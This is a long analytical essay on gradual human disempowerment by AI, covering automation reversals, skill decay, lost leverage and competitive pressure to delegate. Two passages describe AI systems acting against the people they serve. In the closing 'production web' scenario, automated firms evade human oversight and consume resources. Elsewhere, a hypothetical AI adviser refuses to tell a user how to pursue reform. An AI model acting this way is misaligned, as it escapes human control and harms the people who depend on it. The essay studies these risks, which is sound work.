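The exam reversal was fast partly because every student received a result on the same morning. A student who got a C after their teacher had predicted an A could compare results with friends by lunchtime. Robodebt letters reached people separately over several years, and many recipients assumed that they had made a mistake. The scheme's errors were obvious, but it took lawyers and campaigners to connect the victims' cases.

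England also had a substitute ready, because teachers had already submitted their grades. The Commonwealth Bank still had its 45 workers. Ford had money and a strong motive, but still needed three years to gather expertise. Michigan's agency had reportedly laid off about a third of its staff when it introduced MiDAS, which would have made proper human review slower to restore. If a housing office had caseworkers record their own decision on each claim before they saw the system's, it could fall back on those decisions, as England did with teachers' grades. If it had let all its caseworkers go, it would have to rebuild their expertise, as Ford did.

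None of these organisations gave a rival a serious advantage by bringing people back. Benefit agencies and exam regulators have no competitors, and 45 salaries are a small expense for Australia's largest bank. Ford had a competitive reason to hire its engineers, because poor quality was losing it money. Klarna, whose AI saves it money, restored the least. This fits the worry that companies will find it hardest to give up automation when it works, though four firms are too few to establish that.

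The rapid reversals also depended on people who could put pressure on the organisation. At the Australian bank, a union had access to a tribunal, and in England, students had the support of sympathetic members of parliament. Welfare claimants had less influence and waited longer. Courts eventually helped them in Australia, but Dutch courts prolonged the harm before helping to end it.

These cases cannot show how often organisations reverse bad decisions to automate, because those that never do, or do so quietly, seldom attract reporters or inquiries. They do show that organisations can reverse automation even when they are large bureaucracies or have used it for years.

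However, most of these reversals happened because the systems performed badly. Customers waited on the phone, cars had faults, and claimants received demands for money they did not owe. Like the AI companies' pauses in 2026, these reversals are weak evidence that people would take back influence from a system that works well.

### When the machine worked

Better evidence would come from organisations that brought people back even though the machine did the job at least as well. Such cases are rare, and those that exist only partly resemble gradual disempowerment.

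Ofqual wanted grades to mean roughly the same as in earlier years, and by that standard England's exam algorithm did better than the teachers. In 2019, about a quarter of A-level grades were an A or A*, the two highest. The share was about 28% under the algorithm and about 38% under the teachers' grades. The government gave up that consistency because individual students had lost grades for reasons unrelated to their own work. The algorithm was often wrong about individuals, so the government was still reversing visible errors. The reversal was also easier because a generous teacher's grade gave nobody an obvious reason to complain.

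Toyota brought people back so that they would understand the production process well enough to improve it. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workplaces in Japan where people did jobs by hand, including forging crankshafts that machines had been making. Toyota reported less waste as a result. LaMoreaux gave a similar reason for IBM's entry-level hiring when she warned that companies that stop recruiting beginners will run short of experienced staff later. Both companies acted before a disaster forced them to, but they wanted people's knowledge to improve production, which is not a reason to give people the final say.

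Germany's return to hand-counted ballots comes closest to restoring human control for its own sake. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on machines that recorded and counted their votes electronically. Ulrich Wiesner, a physicist, and his father Joachim, a political scientist, challenged the use of these machines in the Federal Constitutional Court. In March 2009 the court ruled that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, and that these machines did not allow it. The court had no evidence that the machines had miscounted, and it let the election result stand. Germans have voted on paper in federal elections ever since.

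The Wiesners could rely on a constitutional principle that elections must be public, so they did not have to prove that the machines had harmed anyone. The court applied the principle even though paper ballots take longer to count. Returning to paper was also easy, because most of the country had never stopped counting by hand and no other country gained anything from Germany's slower count. A legislature could write a comparable rule for housing claims, such as a right to a decision by a person who has read the file and can explain the decision. Caseworkers could then object to losing that role even if the AI system made fewer mistakes than they did, and the office would have to keep enough of them to meet the rule.

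## Whether people keep the skills to take work back

A legal right to a human decision helps claimants only if caseworkers can still judge a claim, and automation takes away the practice that maintains this skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Once a plant runs itself, its operators watch the system and take over if it fails. But skills fade without use, so after years of watching, a once-skilled operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Taking over is also harder than ordinary work, because something has usually gone wrong already.

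Bainbridge doubted that classroom lessons could replace practice, because operators learn to run a plant by acting and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

Supervising an automated system is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy out a reading without taking it in. If an organisation installed a computer because the computer makes better decisions than people do, its staff have no good way to tell which of those decisions to reject.

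Her last irony is that the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. A housing office that automated to cut costs would have to pay its caseworkers to practise work that the system already does well.

Skill can disappear from a person, a profession or an organisation. A person who stops practising gets worse over months. A profession that stops training successors shrinks over decades, even if its remaining members are as good as ever. An organisation can lose an unwritten method on the day the last person who knows it leaves.

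### Pilots and doctors

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in planes with a navigation computer. They could still control the plane by hand quite well, although only two said they sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them practised any more, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

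The researchers also turned off the cockpit's failure warnings and made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. So did seven of the eleven who checked. A caseworker might likewise notice that the refusals look odd but be unable to work out why.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Paying attention may preserve the skill, or better pilots may pay more attention. Casner and colleagues also had no record of how well these pilots navigated before they relied on computers, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. In a 1971 experiment that did measure skill loss, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their cognitive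 skills, such as remembering procedures, had declined significantly.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths but still did some examinations without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

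A fall of that size matters to patients, but AI may not have caused it. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomising, so the mix of patients may have changed, or detection may have varied with the season.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in Norway, which added a final phase in which doctors stopped using the AI. The researchers measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

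Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may get worse while they use AI and recover once they stop, which would make correction easier. But their trial could have missed a lasting loss of skill. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate as low as about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

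Doctors in both countries also kept performing the whole examination themselves, while software marked the screen. A caseworker who stops reading files loses much more practice than those doctors did.

### Learning with an assistant

People who start work after AI arrives may never acquire the skill. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library by completing two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest in debugging, which people need in order to check an AI system's code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

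The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the engineers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. That fits Bainbridge's view that people learn by acting and seeing what happens. Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

Two later studies found similar results, but both have weaknesses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants wrote programs with AI and 26 without. Two days later, 41% of the AI users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. But the group without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may partly explain why they remembered more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people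 who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had never asked solved 3.86. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

All three studies measured learning over hours or days. A trainee who uses AI for two years might catch up or fall further behind.

### Fewer beginners

A profession can also lose skill because employers hire fewer beginners, the danger IBM's head of human resources warned about. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations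 is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Firms that kept their experts and stopped training successors would produce this pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), although the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

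Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they estimated the two effects together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They think that beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* also notes that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

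Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work would not explain why the gap is concentrated where AI automates tasks. The two teams also measured different things: one counted young people in work, and the other measured the junior share of new hires. It is still unclear how much AI contributed. Either way, fewer people are learning these jobs, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better management could help remote trainees, but it would do little for them if firms no longer needed beginners' work.

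Such a gap can last much longer than the hiring freeze that caused it. Take a profession of 1,000 people in which 4% retire each year and nobody enters. After ten years,

1,000 × 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 665

people remain, or about two thirds. If training then resumes and takes eight years, only about 480 are left when the first trainees qualify. Suppose that 80 people qualify each year from then on, twice the 40 who used to keep the numbers steady. The profession gets back to 1,000 about 27 years after it stopped taking people on.

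It would also be short of teachers, with 480 experts for 640 trainees just before the first class qualified, compared with 1,000 experts for 320 trainees in the past. This is an extreme case, since the payroll study doesn't describe any occupation as having stopped hiring beginners altogether. But the shortage might not show at first, as in the housing office that stopped taking trainees. After three years the profession would still have 885 people, all of them experienced.

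### What nobody wrote down

In the 1980s the United States manufactured a classified material codenamed Fogbank for its W76 nuclear warheads. When it set out to refurbish the warheads in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make the material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed, Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, found that the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The audit also found that problems with Fogbank led to $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year.

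The agency had foreseen the problem. It planned to build a new factory early, test the process at an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the factory started about a year late, and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore blames terrible management and denies that the audit showed a lack of expertise. Bad management clearly made things worse, but the job would have been much easier if the managers' predecessors had kept proper records.

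Even good records might have left something out. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, and a modern cleaning step removed it. An experienced caseworker may similarly rely on cues she has never put into words, so a manual she wrote before retiring would omit them.

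The agency eventually relearned the process, and it says in a statement published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. This is evidence that an organisation with enough money can recover a lost skill. But a weapons agency can test whether a material works, while a housing office trying to recover its old standard of judgement would have no test as definite.

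### Skills that people brought back

Unlike most of the firms and governments that brought people back, the US Navy restored a skill while the technology that had replaced it was still working well. The Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite positioning was easier and far more accurate. It began teaching the subject again in 2015, mainly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

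The Navy could draw on textbooks and yearly tables that set out the whole method, and on the academy that trains American merchant officers, which had never stopped teaching it. Students can also check their answers against the satellite position. But lessons at an academy do not give sailors regular practice, and the 1971 pilot study suggests that people can forget procedures like these within months.

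Many lost skills are not worth restoring. Few engineers can now use a slide rule, but they could learn from an old manual if every calculator failed. An office that tried to preserve its staff's ability to do everything they once did by hand would waste time the staff could spend on difficult claims.

AI may also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials in which the result depended on whether the person or the AI did the practising. In one trial of about a thousand high-school students, those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than those who worked without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without the tutor. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

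The design of the tool also matters. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people using a purpose-built learning system gained about half a standard deviation more than people using an ordinary assistant, although the system did not clearly beat an assistant set up as a teacher. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so the difference may come from the individual doctors rather than their training.

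A housing office could use AI to teach trainees by having them decide a claim first and then asking the system to criticise their reasoning. This would be slower than letting the system decide, so an office under pressure to clear a backlog might use the system only to process claims, even if it would be excellent for teaching.

### The abilities that correction needs

If caseworkers forgot how to write letters quickly, the office would send letters more slowly for a few weeks after it withdrew the AI. But the office could not function without people who can judge a difficult claim, catch the AI's mistakes and run the office when the AI is gone.

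Judgement is probably the hardest of these to replace, and there is little evidence on how it decays. The pilots did worse at working out where they were than at controlling the plane, and the AI-assisted engineers fell furthest behind in debugging. Both findings suggest that diagnosis is vulnerable, but a plane's position and whether a program works can be checked. None of these studies followed people who had spent years delegating decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a tenant had a good reason to leave her last home.

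Catching mistakes also takes practice, and a reliable system gives people little of it. Planted errors would provide more, but Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone deliberately made it fail more often. The office could avoid this by using a separate set of old claims and telling caseworkers that some of the decisions were wrong. It should also vary the errors. In the 747 simulator, pilots whose airline training had included confusing instrument readings did no better than the other pilots, and Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

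Knowledge of how to run the office is easier to preserve because staff can write much of it down, but it is easy to overlook because no single caseworker knows all of it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, much like having caseworkers decide one claim in ten without AI. If the caseworkers handled those claims from application to payment, they would find gaps in the written instructions while a colleague could still fill them.

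The deadline for taking work back can therefore come sooner than you would expect from the staff list. If the last experienced caseworkers have spent years signing recommendations without reading the files, they will need retraining before they can teach anyone else.

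## Whether people keep the power to force a correction

Even skilled caseworkers cannot take work back if the ministry prefers the AI system. They need leverage, the power to make others change course, for instance by voting, striking, withholding taxes or refusing orders. Much of this leverage comes from being needed, so as people delegate more to AI, they could lose the means to force a correction just when they start to want one.

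### How delegation weakens leverage

If twenty caseworkers decide every claim in a housing office, they can stop the work on the first day of a strike. Once AI decides the routine claims and five people handle appeals, a strike only lengthens the appeals queue.

The number of strikers matters less than how easily the employer can replace them. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government kept many planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff. In January 2019, after a government shutdown had left controllers unpaid for weeks, about ten people were absent at two centres, which delayed flights along the east coast. President Trump agreed to end the shutdown that day, though he was under other pressure too.

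Workers' leverage may rise before it falls. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. While an employer still needs people for a few essential jobs, those people can ask for a lot. But they lose that leverage once AI can do those jobs, and they may not know when that will happen.

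Governments need people in more ways than firms do. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on those citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within days. A government with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would need fewer people in its security forces, and might be able to predict and stop a protest before it grew.

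In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe the same problem in terms of investment. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology firms offer free meals because skilled programmers could work elsewhere. If AI brings in the money instead, neither kind of spending pays off. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government would have less reason to pay for them.

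A government could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. This would protect their incomes, but *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that it would also reverse who depends on whom. Citizens would live on payments that the government could threaten to cut off.

### The evidence from oil states

Nobody has yet observed a government that depends on AI for its income. The closest comparison is a rentier state, which depends on oil or similar income. If people have leverage because their government needs them, people in rentier states should have less of it.

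Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. He found a similar pattern for other minerals but not for farm exports. This fits the argument about leverage, because mines and oil wells employ few people and much of their income goes to the state, while farms employ many people and their income goes mostly to private owners.

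Ross considered three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, it can pay for larger security forces, and its economy can grow without the education and new kinds of work that usually promote democracy. He found at least limited support for all three. The link between taxation and representation is disputed, however. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand accountable government, although heavy taxes had caused revolts there.

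Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing countries can mistake older differences for the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differed in many ways before either produced oil. Bad government can also make a country look more reliant on resources, because reliance is usually measured by dividing resource exports by the size of the economy. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and one has an economy of $20 billion and the other of $100 billion, the first looks five times as reliant, but bad government may have kept its economy small.

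Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, in many cases starting before the country produced oil. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy. Latin America also fits the theory badly. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours.

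In reply, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross found in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after governments nationalised the industry and took far more of the money. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the long history that Haber and Menaldo studied includes many years in which oil did little to make governments less dependent on their citizens. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

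Oil seems to help dictators stay in power, but the evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, a strong democracy has a reasonable chance of surviving a large new source of income.

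Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much can depend on politics. According to research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's was still 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. So oil states seem to support the idea that people's leverage over rulers matters, even where they cast doubt on the idea that lost tax revenue removes it.

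AI could leave people with more power than oil does in one respect and less in another. Oil revenue comes largely from foreign buyers, while an AI company may depend on customers at home, who could stop buying. But every oil state has needed human soldiers, police and officials. Norway kept its democracy while people did nearly all the work of government and most of the work in the economy. Oil states therefore provide no evidence of what happens when a government can also replace the people who carry out its orders.

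### Advisers and votes

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most detailed objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* in the LessWrong discussion. He assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what their users want. He argues that shareholders, board members and voters would then still have formal control, and would vote against any arrangement that an honest AI adviser warned would leave them powerless. A selfish wish to keep their own power would be enough to make them do this, even if they didn't care about humanity or cooperate with anyone.

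Greenblatt doesn't expect every organisation to behave well. If some drifted from their purpose, he expects the rest of society to notice and use the courts, which would limit the loss to part of the world's resources. He also thinks protecting people would be cheap. Feeding everyone costs about 1% of the world's economic output, and that share would fall if AI made the economy much larger.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, answered that Greenblatt overestimates how much control powerful people have even now. A chief executive or prime minister serves the organisation's interests in return for status and money, and may believe these interests are her own. An AI adviser would not necessarily be free to help either. If the government supervised it, it might tell a user that only a major reform of government would protect him, then refuse to explain how to bring one about.

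Another co-author described two teams competing for power. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but insists that its people stay in charge. The co-author expects A to win, with its people no longer in control. Greenblatt replied that B's AI could seek power just as effectively while leaving the final say to people, so B's condition would put it at very little disadvantage.

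Greenblatt accepted that making the AI trustworthy might take time. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If B spends an extra month on safety, it finishes first only if it had a lead of more than a month, and the chance of that is one third. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's chance of both winning and keeping control is one sixth, compared with one half if it had needed no delay. Greenblatt thinks B would face this delay only once. His opponent thinks B would face it repeatedly, because checking that each new system is trustworthy would continue to take a lot of time and effort.

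Even good advisers may not solve a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by continuing even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Suppose the twenty caseworkers could stop the automation by striking, but only if fifteen joined. An honest adviser might tell each caseworker that striking would lose her a month's pay and that her decision would probably not affect the result. All twenty could then lose their jobs by following sound advice. The advisers could do better by arranging a binding pledge that took effect once fifteen people had signed it, but only if the advisers could communicate and the law allowed such a strike. The pledge would also achieve little once the office could run without the strikers. Greenblatt conceded that advisers might find coordination problems harder to solve.

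His argument better supports the claim that some people would keep power than the claim that most would. He said that a typical person should not find it reassuring, and he takes seriously the danger that a small group would seize control. A shareholder in the company that supplies the housing office could vote to change the company's policy. A claimant who owns no shares would have to rely on an election, a court or the goodwill of shareholders.

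### Resistance before and after the harm

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to use their leverage while they have it. Psychologists have found that people often try to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 supports his view. The writers struck while studios still needed them, and after 148 days they won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI.

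He also argues that people may act before the harm arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development. Fear of losing their jobs can lead people to protest while they are still employed and can therefore still strike. Whether AI caused a particular round of layoffs may not matter, since people respond to what they believe caused it. This makes early resistance more likely, but it could also lead people to attack the wrong cause.

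Jedlička writes that resistance may grow if its causes remain, but that its timing is hard to predict, so it won't necessarily grow in step with harm. Gradual disempowerment could continue for years before unrest broke out with little apparent warning. If the government then suppressed the unrest, the existing order could become stronger for decades.

### Rights without economic weight

People can also keep formal rights after losing economic importance. Most pensioners have stopped working and can't threaten to strike, yet governments are wary of upsetting them. In July 2024, the British government announced that it would stop winter fuel payments to about 10 million pensioners. After months of protest and poor local election results, it restored the payments for about 9 million of them in June 2025. The pensioners were able to force this correction largely because they vote.

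Pensioners have help that people in an automated economy might lack. They have working children, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Their votes matter because officials count them honestly and ministers leave office when they lose. The government relies on people to serve as officials, judges and police officers, so it needs their cooperation. The example shows that a group can do without economic leverage while others still have it, but it is less clear that a whole population could.

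The English landed aristocracy had both wealth and formal rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's argument that aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the capital. Their formal power declined more slowly. The House of Lords could still veto laws in 1909, generations after the rise of industry, when it rejected the elected government's budget. Two years later, Parliament removed its veto over budgets and reduced its power over most other laws to a delay. Formal rights may give people decades to act, but they may not protect them forever.

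### A window for correction

A simple model brings these arguments together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let *D* be the share of important work and decisions that people have delegated to AI, from 0 to 1. Suppose that people's motive to correct the situation grows with *D*, because they have lost more, and that their ability to force a correction is 1 − *D*, because others need them less. The pressure for correction is then

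pressure = *D* × (1 − *D*).

As delegation grows, people have more reason to force a change but less power to do so, and by the end they have no power left. Pressure peaks at 0.25, when *D* is 0.5. If a correction needs a pressure of more than 0.2, it can happen only while *D* is between about 0.28 and 0.72. This window lasts about nine years if delegation grows by 5 percentage points a year, and four and a half years if it grows by 10. If a correction needs a pressure above 0.25, it cannot happen, however slowly delegation grows.

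Small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. People might react to the level of delegation from two years earlier, because statistics appear late or harms take time to show. They might instead react to the level they expect in two years, as Jedlička suggests they could. Or a fifth of their ability to force a correction might rest on votes and legal rights that survive full delegation, which would make that ability 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *D*).

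| Assumption | Growth in delegation, points a year | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 5 | 28% | 72% | 9 years |
| Basic model, faster | 10 | 28% | 72% | 4.5 years |
| People react two years late | 5 | 50% | 60% | 2 years |
| People react two years late, slower | 2.5 | 36% | 69% | 13 years |
| People react two years early | 5 | 13% | 77% | 13 years |
| A fifth of ability survives | 5 | 25% | 100% | 15 years |

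Slower delegation is especially valuable when people react late. With a two-year delay, halving the speed of delegation extends the window from two years to thirteen. This assumes that people's motive depends on how much they have lost. If their idea of normal shifts as their losses grow, slower change may weaken the motive instead, as in the earlier model of felt loss. Rising incomes may also keep people content until late in the process. If their motive is therefore *D*² rather than *D*, the pressure never exceeds 0.15 and there is no window.

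*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reports a simulation with a similar deadline. Human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt the usual safeguards, such as ways for people to contest decisions. These figures also depend on the author's assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence for any particular deadline.

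People could measure each term in the model, at least roughly. For *D*, governments could track the share of decisions that AI makes, or AI's share of national income, which *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends counting separately from labour and capital. Surveys, complaints and votes for parties that promise to limit AI would indicate the motive. Ability is harder to measure, but a ministry could record how long each service would keep running during a strike, and how many people would have to cooperate before an unlawful order took effect. The threshold stands for whatever a correction has to overcome, including the votes it needs, the money its opponents spend and the difficulty of going back.

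Where a government gets its revenue is another measure of people's ability to force a correction. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when budgets come to resemble those of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. Norway's record suggests that such a change would be a reason to check whether elections and courts still work, but not proof that they have failed.

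People could also lengthen the window. Good records would let them react sooner. A law requiring human officers to command the police and armed forces would keep the government dependent on people where refusal matters most, though rival states might make such a law hard to keep. Governments could also make corrections easier to force, for example by giving every claimant a right to a human decision that can be enforced in court. One person could then start a correction without organising a strike or winning an election. In the basic model, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.16 lengthens the window from nine years to twelve. Caseworkers and claimants have the best chance of winning such a right while the office still needs all twenty caseworkers to decide its claims.

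## Why restraint costs more as rivals delegate

A housing office can honour a claimant's right to a human decision without losing business, because it has no competitors. Most companies do have competitors, and one that keeps people in charge while its rivals let AI decide may lose customers. Its managers may therefore delegate even if they would prefer that nobody did. This is the same collective-action problem that could keep caseworkers from striking, except that here each rival that delegates makes it more expensive for the remaining companies to hold back.

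### A game with ten insurers

Suppose that ten insurers each choose whether to let AI settle their claims. An insurer gains 3 units by delegating. Each time one delegates, all ten, including that one, lose 0.5 units each, perhaps because fewer people train as claims assessors and the industry runs short of expertise. An insurer that holds back loses a further 0.4 units for every rival that delegates, because faster and cheaper rivals take its customers. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

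If *k* rivals delegate, an insurer ends up with

3 − 0.5 × (*k* + 1) if it delegates, and

−0.5*k* − 0.4*k* if it holds back.

Holding back therefore costs it 2.5 + 0.4*k*.

| Rivals that delegate | Result of delegating | Result of holding back | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −2.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −5.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | −2.0 | −8.1 | 6.1 |

Each insurer does better by delegating, whatever the others do, so all ten delegate and each ends at −2. If they had all held back, each would have stayed at 0. Garrett Hardin's herders overgraze their shared pasture for much the same reason.

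An insurer loses least by keeping an agreement not to delegate at the start, when it gives up only 2.5. But nobody has felt any harm then. After five insurers have delegated, each of them is still better off than before. The other five are losing money, but this looks like ordinary competition and gives them a reason to delegate too. The delegators become worse off than they were at the start only when a seventh insurer joins. By then, an insurer that went back to human assessors on its own would lose 4.9, almost twice what it would have given up by not delegating at the start.

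The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices like this in a 1973 paper that began with ice hockey. Many players wanted a rule requiring helmets, but few would wear one while their opponents did not. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players. Schelling asked how many people must hold back together to do better than if no one did. Among the ten insurers, the answer is eight. If two delegate, the other eight end at −1.8, slightly better than the −2 they would get if all ten delegated. If three delegate, the other seven end at −2.7, which is worse than having no agreement.

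The game's result depends heavily on the size of the shared cost. If each delegation cost every insurer 0.2 instead of 0.5, all ten would delegate, each would gain 1, and they would need no agreement. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology could reasonably expect this. The game also assumes that the insurers suffer the harm themselves, while much of the harm from gradual disempowerment would fall on workers and citizens. If all of it fell on them, each insurer would gain 3, and the insurers would have no reason of their own to agree on restraint.

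### The production web

A company that holds back from delegating to AI may lose trading partners as well as price-conscious customers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story of how it could lose those partners. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Other software and robots then replace most workers. Goods get cheaper, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

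Automated companies make deals faster than companies run by people, so they prefer to deal with one another. Companies that keep human staff fall behind, then either close or automate too. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this network a production web. It no longer needs human workers or customers, so it has no commercial reason to protect people, and it begins to use up farmland and drinking water.

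In the story, the change is so gradual that people struggle to agree when to act. Auditors learn little because the companies keep few records that people can follow, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone is sure the companies do not, people depend on them for basic needs. Even a successful shutdown would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine.

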